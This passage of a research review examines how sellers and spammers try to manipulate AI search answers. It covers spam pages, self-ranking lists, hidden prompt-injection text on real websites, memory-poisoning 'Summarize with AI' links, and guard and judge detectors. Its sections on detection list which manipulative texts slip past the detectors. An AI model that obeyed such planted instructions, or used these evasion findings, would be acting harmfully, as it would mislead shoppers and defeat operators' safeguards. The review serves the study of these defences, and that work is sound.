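These rates don't measure how much of the blocking was a defence against spam. The test included only pages that had already succeeded on Google, so they would do worse elsewhere even if no other engine filtered spam. If every spam page had a 1% chance of reaching the top results on any engine, regardless of how it did on the others, about 99% of the pages that succeeded on one engine would fail on a second, even though the second was no better at resisting spam.

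Ordinary pages would probably have failed retrieval at a similar rate. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's searches returned about 26 pages per question and that only 3% of them were in Google's top 50 for the same rewritten queries. That is less than one shared page per question, so a typical page in Google's top 50 had at most a 1.6% chance of being in ChatGPT's list. This is close to the 1.8% of spam pages that got through retrieval, though the spam test used different questions and products. To tell spam filtering apart from low overlap with Google, Chen's group would have needed to test ordinary pages from the same Google results as a comparison.

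The ChatGPT result also has little to do with spam, because ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the terms. In 31% of these cases it refused on safety grounds, and in the rest it treated the bare search term as a statement instead of a request to search. A shopper who asks a full question about earbuds would trigger a search much more often.

Semantic confusion got through most often, though its blocking rate was still 99.58%. Keyword stuffing never got past retrieval. But when the researchers checked 100 pages that their classifier had labelled as semantic confusion, only 77 were labelled correctly, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary pages.

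Chen's group also tested whether query rewriting protects against spam. They sent the products' rewritten queries to Google and looked for the original spam page. According to the paper's text, 98.16% of the rewritten queries no longer returned it, or 98.54% according to a table in the same appendix. Even among rewritten queries that were almost identical to the original in wording and meaning, only about 10% still found the page.

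Changing a few letters seems unlikely to remove nine out of ten pages from Google's results. Spam pages come and go quickly, and some had probably dropped out between the two searches. The paper doesn't report searching Google again for the original terms as a control, so the test can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of time. Rewriting probably does hurt pages tuned to one exact phrase, but 98% is an upper limit on that effect.

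### 450 test sites on one domain

For the second part of the study, Chen's group built its own websites. Each of the 450 sites advertised a different invented brand of the same type of product. The group made 50 sites of each of nine kinds: one without any optimisation, one with semantic confusion, and seven with techniques aimed at AI search. Three of these seven had the largest effects:

- Rewritten-query stuffing puts many likely rewritten queries into the page.
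- Segmented text halves the average length of the paragraphs.
- Nested structure adds another level of subheadings.

The other four techniques are adding links between the group's own sites, adding images, cutting text unrelated to the product, and arranging the page as questions and answers. The group left out prompt injection because other researchers had already studied it.

The prompts told each product to search only the researchers' domain and to recommend something from it. The group asked ten times per product and counted how often sites of each kind appeared. Its table shows each kind's share of all successes, so an equal split among the nine kinds would be 11.1% each. A share of 25% means that a quarter of the test sites in the answers were of that kind, not that an attack worked 25% of the time.

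The table below shows the shares in the final answers. The totals are reconstructed from those shares. For instance, Perplexity's shares are all multiples of 12.5%, and the smallest total that fits them is eight.

| Product | Smallest total that fits | No optimisation | Rewritten-query stuffing | Segmented text | Nested structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8 | 0% | 25% | 38% | 0% |
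| Komo | 41 | 2% | 27% | 41% | 0% |
| Khoj | 85 | 15% | 16% | 22% | 31% |
| Storm | 221 | 14% | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| Perplexica | 31 | 19% | 0% | 52% | 6% |
| GPT Researcher | 37 | 0% | 24% | 59% | 0% |

Open WebUI retrieved some of the sites but cited none. The two best-known products are missing from the results because the models behind them, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, refused to open any of the addresses. The researchers suspect that strict rules on fetching pages caused this. Perplexity is the only widely used product left, and its 38% for segmented text probably means three out of eight sites.

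The paper concludes that rewritten-query stuffing and segmented text double the manipulation rate. If the reconstructed totals are right, 95 of the 423 successes came from sites with segmented text, 72 from sites with rewritten-query stuffing and 51 from sites without optimisation. On those totals, segmented text nearly doubles the baseline and stuffing raises it by about 40%. However, more than half of the successes come from Storm, where segmented text did worse than no optimisation.

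The domain restriction also removed all outside competition, so the experiment only compares the researchers' page styles with one another. The shares could look the same even if an engine with free choice cited the researchers' sites in one answer out of a thousand. A seller could reasonably conclude that short paragraphs are worth trying, but not that they will get its page ahead of the established earbud brands.

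Newer models have also replaced those in the test. ChatGPT's website already ran GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant when Jiang's group studied it.

### Ordinary posts on ten engines in 2026

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues tested whether someone with a new account on a public platform could get a post into AI answers. This is the most recent of these live tests, run in March and April 2026 by a group that shares several members with Chen's. They tested ten engines, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and the Chinese assistants Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen. Their prompts did not restrict the search to particular websites, and their articles contained no planted instructions.

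The researchers first asked each engine 120 questions and counted which websites it cited. They then picked nine publishing platforms that the engines cited often and that accepted posts from new accounts. They published articles on each platform about three topics: an invented concept, an opinion on an established subject, and an invented product. Every article contained markers, made-up phrases or numbers that could not have come from another source. For seven days, the researchers asked every engine about each topic.

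| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Answers citing one, after an engine's first citation | Answers citing one, all engines and days (estimate) | Answers repeating a marker, after an engine's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 9% | 5% |

The estimates assume that the 1,004 answers divide evenly among the three topics. They are lower than the group's main rates because those rates leave out both engines that never cited an article and the days before an engine's first citation.

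The invented concept is an easy case because nothing else on the web covered it. The product is closer to a seller's situation, and the effect there was small. Only Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen cited the product articles. ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok did not cite them in the first week, although seven of the nine publishing platforms were Chinese, which put the English-language engines at a disadvantage. Even when an engine cited a product article, it rarely repeated the article's distinctive claims.

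The choice of website mattered a lot. For five little-known places, Liu and colleagues published one article on a platform that the engines often cited and a matching one on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first in all five pairs. On the rarely or never cited sites, the best case needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site were not cited within a week. An earbud company's own shop page is more like the WordPress site than the popular platform, though an established shop may do better than a new blog. The five comparisons used different topics, so they don't show how many posts on one site generally match one post on another.

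The test also measured delays, which a laboratory index does not have. Engines that cited the articles took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so. At that rate, testing the 25 drafts of *Attack-in-the-Chain* one after another would take between 25 days and more than four months. False claims can also remain in AI answers after their source is deleted. The researchers deleted all the articles after eleven days, but Doubao still cited the text about the invented concept four days later.

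### What live and laboratory tests can measure

Pfrommer's test and most of Nestaas's assumed retrieval, since their prompts named the page or its domain. Chen's spam test mainly measured retrieval, using pages written for a different search engine. Liu's posts had to get through every stage, but two of the three main topics had no competing pages on the same subject. None of these tests measured a product page's overall chance of ranking first for an ordinary shopping question against established sellers.

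Laboratory pipelines come closer to that case because their collections can contain real competing products without misleading any shopper. They also let researchers find the cause of a failure. Yin's group could tell that BM25 had dropped half of the products with an instruction override by reading the list at every stage. Chen's group could not separate retrieval from summarising for ChatGPT and Gemini, which do not show all the pages they retrieve. Other groups can also repeat laboratory experiments, since the models and index can be kept unchanged, whereas Chen and Koudas found that retrieval and the models' knowledge changed from week to week on live engines.

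Live tests can reveal obstacles and opportunities that a laboratory pipeline would include only if its designer had thought of them, such as engines that refuse to open certain sites, the advantage of publishing on a popular platform, and citations that remain after their source is gone. They can also prove that an attack is possible, as the GitHub test did for planted instructions in 2024. Neither of the 2026 studies planted instructions, and the older results are weak evidence of how the engines of late 2026 would respond to them.

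## How sites and sellers are seen to manipulate AI search

The best-documented way companies try to influence AI answers is by publishing ordinary articles that recommend their own products. Far fewer websites hide instructions for language models in their pages, and some companies use links meant to change what a customer's AI assistant remembers. Much of the evidence comes from firms that sell marketing or security services, and few of them checked whether a method changed what an AI search engine recommended.

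### Lists in which a company ranks itself first

An earbud maker can publish an article called "The 10 best running earbuds of 2026" that puts its own model first and lists nine rivals below it, which marketers call a self-promotional listicle. The maker needs only a blog and a guess at what shoppers will ask. The format may work particularly well in AI search, because Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often adds the current year or a famous brand to its search queries, and a list like this contains both.

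Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, analysed ChatGPT's answers to 750 prompts about software, products and marketing agencies, such as "best home treadmill". He works for Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. "Best" lists on blogs, including those by independent reviewers, made up 43.8% of the pages ChatGPT cited. Lists from the website of a company that ChatGPT recommended appeared in 34% of the answers about software, 17% of those about agencies and 4% of those about products.

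Allsopp explains that few product companies publish such lists, since Nike, for example, won't recommend Reebok. An earbud maker's list could therefore still work, despite the low figure for products. For 87% of the product answers, the sources included a recommended maker's own product page, but well-known brands may account for most of those pages.

These numbers don't show that publishing a list causes a recommendation. Allsopp checked 750 lists by hand and found that ChatGPT mostly recommended brands near the top. But a popular product would do well in both the lists and the answers even if ChatGPT ignored the order of the lists. Lists whose publishers rank themselves first are also common in ordinary search. They appeared on 169 of 250 Google results pages for "best" software queries, so an engine could cite many of them without favouring them. Allsopp nevertheless recommends that agencies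 and software companies publish them.

Allsopp also found that about 35% of the cited lists were on sites that few reputable websites link to. This shows that a list on such a site can be cited, but not how likely that is, because he did not count the ones ChatGPT ignored. Liu's group found that posts on rarely cited sites did much worse than posts on popular platforms.

Marketing firms disagree about whether the tactic is losing its effect. In Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* of 232,000 citations over twelve weeks, self-promotional lists accounted for 3.6% of ChatGPT's citations, 10.3% of those in Google's AI Mode and 10.4% of Perplexity's, with no clear decline. These rates look much lower than Allsopp's because Peec AI counts citations, while Allsopp counts answers that contain a list. If an answer cites one list among 20 sources, the list is 5% of its citations, but Allsopp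 would count the whole answer.

Peec AI attributes part of the gap between engines to Zapier, a software company whose website supplied about 1% of ChatGPT's sources and 8% of the other two engines' sources. If every Zapier page counted as a self-promotional list, excluding Zapier would put the rate of such lists between 2% and 3% for all three engines.

Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* instead reports a 30% fall in one month, based on more than two million citations. The two firms used different prompts and possibly different periods, so both could be right. Seer is a marketing agency that had advised its clients against self-serving lists, so a decline would support its advice. Peec also advises against them because they could harm a company's reputation and search ranking, though its own data suggest that they still get cited. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until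 It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, an Ahrefs experiment by Makosiewicz (2026), had similarly mixed results.

Query rewriting could weaken the tactic further. According to Seer Interactive's *The Proof*, ChatGPT 5.5 has begun to search for well-known names in a field instead of a generic phrase such as "top GEO agencies". A list written to match the generic phrase would then have fewer chances to appear. This would probably matter less in small markets, where Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT rarely searches for brand names.

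### Pages on subjects that nobody else covers

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested the method on himself in 2026. As he told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article on his little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, putting himself first and citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. He also wrote a page about hula-hooping traffic police he had invented, and Google's AI Overview repeated it when Pierre-Louis searched for the subject during the interview.

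Germain knew what to ask because he had invented the subject, and he had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search interest in the topic was a flat line. Liu's group had the same advantage with its invented concept, and more engines cited that concept than cited the group's invented product.

Competition mattered even in this tiny field. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page that ranked her first based on a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain champion. By then, his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, and Germain thinks this repetition was the main reason. The later pages didn't need to endorse him, since the BBC article said outright that the claim was false.

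The tip that led Germain to write the hot-dog page was about commercial manipulation. Futurism reports that Harpreet Chatha, who runs an SEO consultancy, showed the BBC a Google AI answer about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey that drew on press releases from paid distribution services. Such releases put promotional text on someone else's website, so the promoter doesn't need a well-known site. The example shows that paid text can reach an AI answer to a question with money at stake, but it doesn't show how many releases failed to do so.

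Germain also told Pierre-Louis that in about 44% of "best" searches, ChatGPT cites a list in which a company ranks itself. That figure appears to be Allsopp's 43.8%, which is the share of all source pages that were "best" lists by any author. The figure for self-ranking lists is much lower.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

Researchers have begun to count planted instructions on real websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and removed tutorials and news articles that only discuss it. In the remaining pages and others from two services that scan internet servers, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on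 2,042 hosts.

Most of these instructions had nothing to do with recommendations. Website owners mainly wanted to forbid the reuse of their content, expose bots or make scrapers return nonsense. About 10% of the instructions tried to improve how an AI system presents a product, website or person. The table shows the aims of these instructions. Some have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

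| Aim | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Make the model cite the page | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| Get a positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Add links to a website | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Promote a job applicant | 48 | 40 | 23 |
| All promotional instructions | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |

One host seems to account for nearly all the attempts to force a citation. It has 541 near-identical instructions that call its pages the authoritative source on a topic and tell the model to trust no other. Because these make up over a third of the promotional total, the number of hosts is a better guide than that total to how many promoters use the method.

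On these figures, promotional instructions are very rare. Even if all 1,257 pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up about one page in a million. An engine that drew 25 pages at random for each question would retrieve one of them in about one question out of 38,000. If the search had caught only 1% of the real number, the rate would still be about one question in 380. Engines don't choose pages at random, and Khodayari's group found higher rates on shopping sites, so engines probably retrieve these pages more often for shopping questions. The most popular websites had fewer. Planted text is far more common in the laboratory test that adds it to every weak candidate than it was on the web in late 2025.

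The group also tested whether models follow these instructions. It gave each of 13 models 100 of the affected pages in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text, and the closed commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs.

This is far below the 99% that Qian's group achieved against some rankers, but the tasks are very different. Ranking requires a model to choose between pages, and Qian's texts were written to interfere with that choice, whereas summarising involves only one page. Most of the instructions from real websites probably had other aims, such as making the model print random numbers. About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical data that a server sends with a page, so some models may not have received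 the instruction in the plain-text format. The test therefore shows that crude instructions rarely take over a summary, but it can't show whether a promotional instruction would raise a page's rank.

Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people checked them. It found instructions to promote one business over others, including an elaborate one that an automated SEO tool seems to have written. If so, at least one tool offers injected instructions to website owners as a feature. Google doesn't say how many promotional instructions it found. It reports a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers data theft and destructive commands, so the rise isn't evidence that more sellers are injecting promotional instructions.

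The Guardian tested hidden text on ChatGPT's search in December 2024, and the OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024) records the result as an AI incident. Heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* describes a fake review page for a camera. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*, the newspaper compared three versions:

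- With no hidden text, ChatGPT gave a normal assessment.
- With a hidden instruction to be favourable, the answer was always entirely positive, even when the visible reviews were negative.
- With hidden praise but no instruction, the answer was again positive.

The journalists sent ChatGPT to the page themselves, so the test didn't check whether a search would retrieve it, and the page had no competitors. The hidden praise is probably more relevant to sellers than the hidden instruction. It works like the imitation reviews in CORE, except that shoppers can't see it. OtterlyAI, which sells tools for monitoring AI visibility, tested white text on a white background and found that Claude, Copilot and Gemini read the text and cited the page.

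Attackers who hide instructions in web pages also need AI agents to find those pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler, one using fake software documentation and the other a fake cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers used black-hat SEO to raise their sites in search results and hidden instructions to steer the AI agents that visited. They wanted the agents to act, for instance by making a payment, so these campaigns provide no evidence about manipulating language-model rankings. The campaigns do show that real attackers work on retrieval separately from the hidden instructions.

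### Links that change an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a method that relies on AI assistants' memory feature, which stores facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. The method doesn't involve retrieval.

1. A company adds a "Summarize with AI" button to its website or an email.
2. The button opens the reader's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in.
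3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.
4. If the assistant saves that request, it may treat it as the reader's own preference in later conversations.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained entire passages of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including a code package called CiteMET. Promoters of these tools call them an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

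A company that uses these links doesn't need to know the shopper's later questions, the rival pages or the ranker. Its instruction also reaches the assistant in the user's own message, which the assistant has more reason to follow than text on a web page. But the method affects only people who click the button. An earbud maker could influence someone who is already reading its website, but not a shopper who has never heard of the company.

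Microsoft did not measure whether any assistant later changed its recommendations. It reports that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in Copilot. Its example of an executive who signs a large contract because of a manipulated recommendation is explicitly hypothetical. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined, so we can't calculate a rate from the 50 prompts. The sample would also miss buttons that nobody shared by email.

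### The business of selling visibility

Most of these promoters are ordinary companies looking for customers, and a growing industry sells them advice and software. Ahrefs, Peec AI and OtterlyAI sell tools that monitor how often AI answers mention or cite a company, and agencies such as Seer advise clients on how to be mentioned or cited more often. The industry focuses mainly on ChatGPT. Across more than 60,000 websites that Ahrefs tracks, ChatGPT sent eight to nine times as many visitors as Perplexity, the next AI-first platform, and Allsopp cites OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

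Agencies also use the methods to promote themselves. Seer Interactive found that many SEO agencies publish lists of the best SEO companies on their own websites, often ranking themselves first. Many of the lists also include other agencies that publish such lists. Seer suspects that the agencies had AI write the lists and published them with little checking. If so, the lists may repeat names that an AI model suggested, and an engine that reads several of them would get matching recommendations from sources that are not independent.

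Firms in this trade have a stake in their own findings. A firm that sells visibility tracking benefits when customers believe they can change their visibility, and an agency that warned against a tactic benefits from evidence that the tactic has stopped working. These firms also count citations because they are easy to collect, but citations don't measure sales. Germain told Pierre-Louis that people click the links in AI answers less often than they used to click search results. A small earbud maker might gain more from an answer that recommends its product without a link than from a link that nobody follows.

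### Real promoters and laboratory attackers

The table compares the documented cases by the parts of a threat model that observers could establish.

| Case | What the promoter knew | Pages controlled | Hidden or open | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-promotional lists | The topic and likely search phrases | Often one list on the company's own site | Open | Firms counted citations; nobody isolated the effect on recommendations |
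| Hot-dog page | The exact subject, and that it had almost no competitors | One page; other sites later repeated it | Open but false | Seen in answers, with no success rate |
| Paid press releases | The topic | Text on other people's websites | Open | One example |
| Promotional instructions on websites | Possibly only how AI systems read pages | From one page to 540 on a single host | Probably hidden in most cases | Tested on summaries, together with other kinds of instruction |
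| Hidden text in the Guardian's test | The question and the page ChatGPT would read | One fake site | Hidden | Seen in answers after ChatGPT was sent to the page |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Nothing about later questions | Links on websites and in emails | Hidden behind a button | Not measured |

Many laboratory attacks assume access to rival pages, a model's weights or feedback from a ranker, but none of these promoters needed it. Companies that publish lists write for a topic and hope the engine finds the page. Their text most resembles CORE's argument style, but CORE had the exact query and the rivals' descriptions, so its success rates don't apply to a company's list.

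Instruction overrides, which were weakened most by the retrieval stage in Yin's pipeline, also appear to be rare among real sellers. Sellers may have learned that overrides don't work, fear being caught, or find an article easier to write. The field evidence isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The scans of Common Crawl are also biased towards finding crude instructions. Khodayari's group found that 99% of the instructions openly tried to replace the model's task, but it had searched for phrases that do this. The search would miss gibberish from a gradient-based attack, unusual wording, most languages other than English, and CORE-style reviews that look like ordinary customer reviews. A website could also cloak an instruction by showing it only to an AI engine's crawler and sending Common Crawl a clean page. Neither scan covered most social media.

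Successful manipulation is harder to notice than a failed attempt. If hidden text moved an earbud page from sixth place to first, the shopper would see an ordinary recommendation, and the seller would have no reason to tell anyone. When an attempt fails, the model may repeat the planted sentence in its answer or warn the user about it, as the closed models did in 25% of the runs in the summarising test. Journalists' demonstrations, by contrast, overrepresent successes, because a failed test rarely becomes a story. Notopoulos's failure became known only because she was challenging a result that was already famous.

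Outsiders who notice a suspicious recommendation can't tell what caused it. They would need to compare the engine's answers with and without the suspected text while the rival pages stayed the same. A seller can approximate this by editing its own page and repeating the question many times, but only the engine's operator can keep the set of candidate pages fixed.

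## Detection tests and the penalties for being caught

A seller whose planted text is ignored by the engine loses only the work that went into it, but if the operator also demotes the website, the seller loses existing visitors too. An earbud maker whose only site brings in customers through ordinary search therefore has more to lose from detection than a spammer who abandons each domain after a few weeks. A threat model that leaves out detection misses this difference. Detectors also flag some honest sellers, and the number of these mistakes limits how harshly an operator can penalize flagged sites.

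### Guards that read the page first

A guard is a classifier that reads a text before the main model does and flags it if it seems harmful or manipulative. Yin and colleagues tried three existing guards on the attacks from their pipeline study. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard screen mainly for harmful content, while Meta's much smaller Prompt Guard 2 screens for prompt injection. They then fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on their own attack texts, using pairs that showed the same product before and after an attack. They trained it on 104 of the 345 available queries and kept half of the 345 for testing. The training and test sets shared no queries, but both included all seven attacks.

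The study scores each guard with F1, which combines two rates:

precision P = attacked pages flagged / all pages flagged

recall R = attacked pages flagged / all attacked pages

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 reaches 100% only if the guard flags every attacked page and no clean one. The score also depends on the mix of pages, because more clean pages mean more chances for a false flag. The group therefore tested a balanced set, with one clean page for each attacked page, and the ranker's top ten from the end-to-end runs, where about one page in ten was attacked. The table's first four F1 columns are for the balanced set.

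| Attack | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard | Fine-tuned guard | Fine-tuned guard, one page in ten attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 21.0% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 79.2% |
| CORE, arguments | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 85.2% |
| CORE, reviews | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 84.4% |
| TAP | 19.7% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 78.9% |
| StealthRank | 25.7% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 98.4% | 82.6% |
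| RAF | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 76.2% |
| Strategic text sequence | 73.8% | 1.5% | 80.6% | 98.6% | 82.1% |
| Average | 26.3% | 7.0% | 26.2% | 96.9% | 81.2% |

No existing guard reliably caught CORE or TAP, which were among the attacks that did best end to end. CORE's text reads like advertising copy and contains little for a guard to flag. Prompt Guard also missed TAP, even though TAP's drafts can contain explicit instructions for the model to promote the product.

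Prompt Guard did much better on the instruction override. Its F1 of 95.6% with no false flags means it caught about 92% of the overrides. A seller who pastes such an instruction into a product page could therefore fail either because the text makes the page harder to retrieve or because a free guard recognises it. The test contained at most a few thousand clean products, so the true rate of false flags could still be around one in 1,000.

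### One manipulated page in a thousand

With one attacked page in ten, about 29% of the fine-tuned guard's flags were false. Yin's group attributes this to the larger number of clean pages, not to an oversensitive guard, and the larger number does explain most of the increase. In the balanced test, the guard flagged just under 3% of clean pages. At that rate, about 21% of its flags would have been false with one attacked page in ten. For the share to reach 29%, either the guard flagged about 4.4% of clean pages, or fewer than one page in ten was attacked because some attacked products had dropped out at retrieval.

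Manipulated pages are probably much rarer than one in ten on a real engine. The share of flags that are correct is

P = R × a / (R × a + f × (1 − a))

where a is the share of pages that are manipulated and f is the share of clean pages that the guard flags. The published figures imply that R is about 95%. Suppose an engine checks 100,000 pages and 100 of them are manipulated. The guard catches 95 of these and also flags about 4,400 clean pages, so 98% of its flags are false. With the lower rate from the balanced test, the share would still be about 97%. To make half of the flags correct, the guard would have to flag fewer than one clean page in 1,000.

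The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published the real share. The web scan by Khodayari's group found a far lower rate, but only for crude instructions.

A high share of false flags matters less if a flag only triggers a closer look. Reviewing 4,500 pages to find 95 manipulated ones might be worthwhile for a large engine. Automatically removing every flagged page would do much more harm. If the guard flags 4.4% of clean pages independently, about 36% of searches with ten clean candidates would lose at least one. The group reports only one setting of the guard, so its results don't show how many attacks a stricter threshold would still catch.

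The study's abstract says that the fine-tuned guard "already detects every attack". It detected every type of attack but not every attacked page, since its F1 on RAF implies that it missed about 15% of them. The more serious gap is that no attacker in the test knew about the guard. The guard was also trained on the same seven attacks it was tested on, with none held out to check whether it could detect an unfamiliar method. CORE's texts follow a template with recurring headings, which the guard may have learned. A seller could have a language model write the same case as two plain paragraphs, and the test does not show whether the guard would detect them.

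The clean pages were also ordinary Amazon listings. Product text that an honest seller had made livelier with a language model might set off the guard more often than those listings did. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an operator who has samples of a current attack can train a detector for it with few resources.

### Telling a seller why its page dropped

A seller can't tell from a guard's score what was wrong with its page. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) aim to record a reason for each demotion, so that a platform can notify the seller and the seller can appeal. They assume the attacker can change only its own listing, like the earbud company. It can test drafts on a ranker but doesn't know about the defence.

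The defence works in four steps.

1. A language model, the judge, reads each candidate and scores it from 0 to 1 on five persuasion techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step reasoning towards a verdict.
2. A formula turns the five scores into one. In practice the highest score decides. A highest score of 0.7 gives a total of 0.53 and a highest score of 0.8 gives 0.59, while the threshold is 0.55.
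3. Two cheaper checks look for gibberish and for text that exaggerates its relevance to the query.
4. The system moves flagged candidates to the bottom of the ranking and records the check and the technique responsible.

In the paper's main example, a CORE review lifted a car-engine hose from tenth place to first. The judge gave the review 0.9 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.8 for attacks on competitors, and the system moved the hose back to tenth. The seller could learn from the record which parts of its text to change.

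The group tested SCI-Defense against 1,152 CORE attacks on Amazon products and web passages, with ten candidates per query. It flagged 89.6% of the argument texts, 96.2% of the imitation reviews and 1.2% of the 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. In a smaller comparison, paraphrasing or shortening every candidate stopped about as many attacks, but 4.0% to 4.5% of honest sellers' items lost a top-three place, compared with 0.6% under SCI-Defense.

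Several details make these results look better than a platform should expect. Three of the contributors, Haibo Jin, Huimin Zeng and Haohan Wang, also worked on CORE, and the paper cites CORE as a source for the two techniques that account for most of the detections. One model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the candidates and judged the texts. The paper lists the company TopCited.ai as an affiliation and says the defence already runs there.

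The defence caught 98–100% of attacks on Amazon listings, but only 50% of the argument texts and 77% of the reviews on web passages. An earbud maker would therefore run less risk of being caught with an article than with its product listing, although the web test covered only 96 queries.

### What the judge misses and whom it wrongly flags

Yu and colleagues also applied the defence to texts that a language model wrote in a single draft, without testing them on a ranker. The table shows a selection, all for Amazon products.

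| Text | Flagged | Improved the product's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Invented certifications and endorsements | 100% | 19% of queries |
| Invented ratings and sales claims | 100% | 21% |
| Invented expert quotations | 70% | 13% |
| Mild persuasion written to avoid detection | 26% | 22% |
| Dense repetition of the query's words | 25% | 37% |
| Made-up statistics | 3% | 14% |
| A more confident tone | 2% | 13% |
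| A long list of uses that fits almost any query | 1% | 18% |

The judge looks for persuasion and does not check whether claims are true, so a made-up number passes if the listing states it plainly. Repeating the query's words raised products in the ranking more often than any other text in the table, and three quarters of these texts escaped detection. The experiment used a fixed candidate list, but in a full pipeline repetition would also help the page get retrieved, so failing to detect it matters more than the ranking test alone suggests.

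The closest test of an attacker who knows the defence involves a simpler detector, a length limit. CORE's texts have a median of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones, and the limit caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews. The group therefore shortened the attacks to a normal length. This cut the share that reached the top three from 51% to about 18%, but 172 of the 197 that succeeded also escaped SCI-Defense. The group leaves a full test against an attacker who knows the judge's criteria to future work.

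The defence rarely flagged honest text. It flagged 1.2% of untouched listings and 1.7% of rewrites that only improved the style. Removing the authority criterion cut the rate for untouched listings to 0.5% without letting any more CORE attacks through, but the group kept the criterion to catch invented endorsements. An earbud maker that lists several genuine certifications and awards could plausibly lose its place because of it.

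However, these tests contain little honest writing that argues for a choice. A reviewer who compares six pairs of earbuds, explains why two pairs fell out during a run and ends with a recommendation uses the two techniques that most influence the judge's decisions. The judge doesn't assess truth, so it can't tell that review from a CORE text by checking whether the run took place. The 1.2% rate therefore applies to ordinary listings and informational passages, and the rate for honest buying guides could be much higher.

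Even with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, about 93% of flags are false if one text in 1,000 is manipulated. The group accepts that a large catalogue would produce many false flags, so it wants sellers to be able to contest them. The recorded reasons would help with appeals, but the verdicts are not entirely stable. When the group paraphrased the judge's instructions, only 71.7% of 180 texts received the same verdict in all five scorings. The outcome of an appeal could therefore depend on how those instructions are worded.

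### Google's and Bing's rules

Search engines forbid much of this conduct whether or not a guard can detect it. Google counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. It added this clarification on 15 May 2026, which according to PPC Land (2026) confirmed that existing rules apply to AI answers and added no new ones. The table compares the rules on the main methods.

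| Method | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Forbids text placed only to manipulate search engines, such as white text on white or text in font size 0 | The 2024 rule on prompt injection covers hidden instructions |
| Planted instructions | No rule by name, but the general ban on manipulating AI answers covers them | Has forbidden them by name since 2024 |
| Mass-produced pages | Forbids many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI wrote them | May leave out large-scale content produced without editorial review |
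| Unnatural wording | Forbids keyword stuffing | Extends its keyword-stuffing rule to text designed to trigger citations or AI responses |

The rule on hidden text depends on the text's purpose. Google allows text that opens when a visitor clicks a tab and text written for screen readers, but not a white-on-white instruction to a language model. An instruction in plain view doesn't break this rule, but Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam it detects.

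Google introduced its rule on mass-produced pages in 2024 (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). Its guidance on generative AI accepts using AI for research and for structuring original content, but warns against generating many pages that add no value. A company that publishes one AI-assisted list of earbuds doesn't obviously break the rule, even if it ranks itself first, but publishing 400 such lists probably does. Google has no rule specifically about self-promotional lists.

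Some rules also limit how an attacker can gather information. Google counts automated queries, including those that check rankings, as spam unless it has given permission. A seller who uses a program to collect rival pages for hundreds of Google queries therefore breaks a rule before editing anything.

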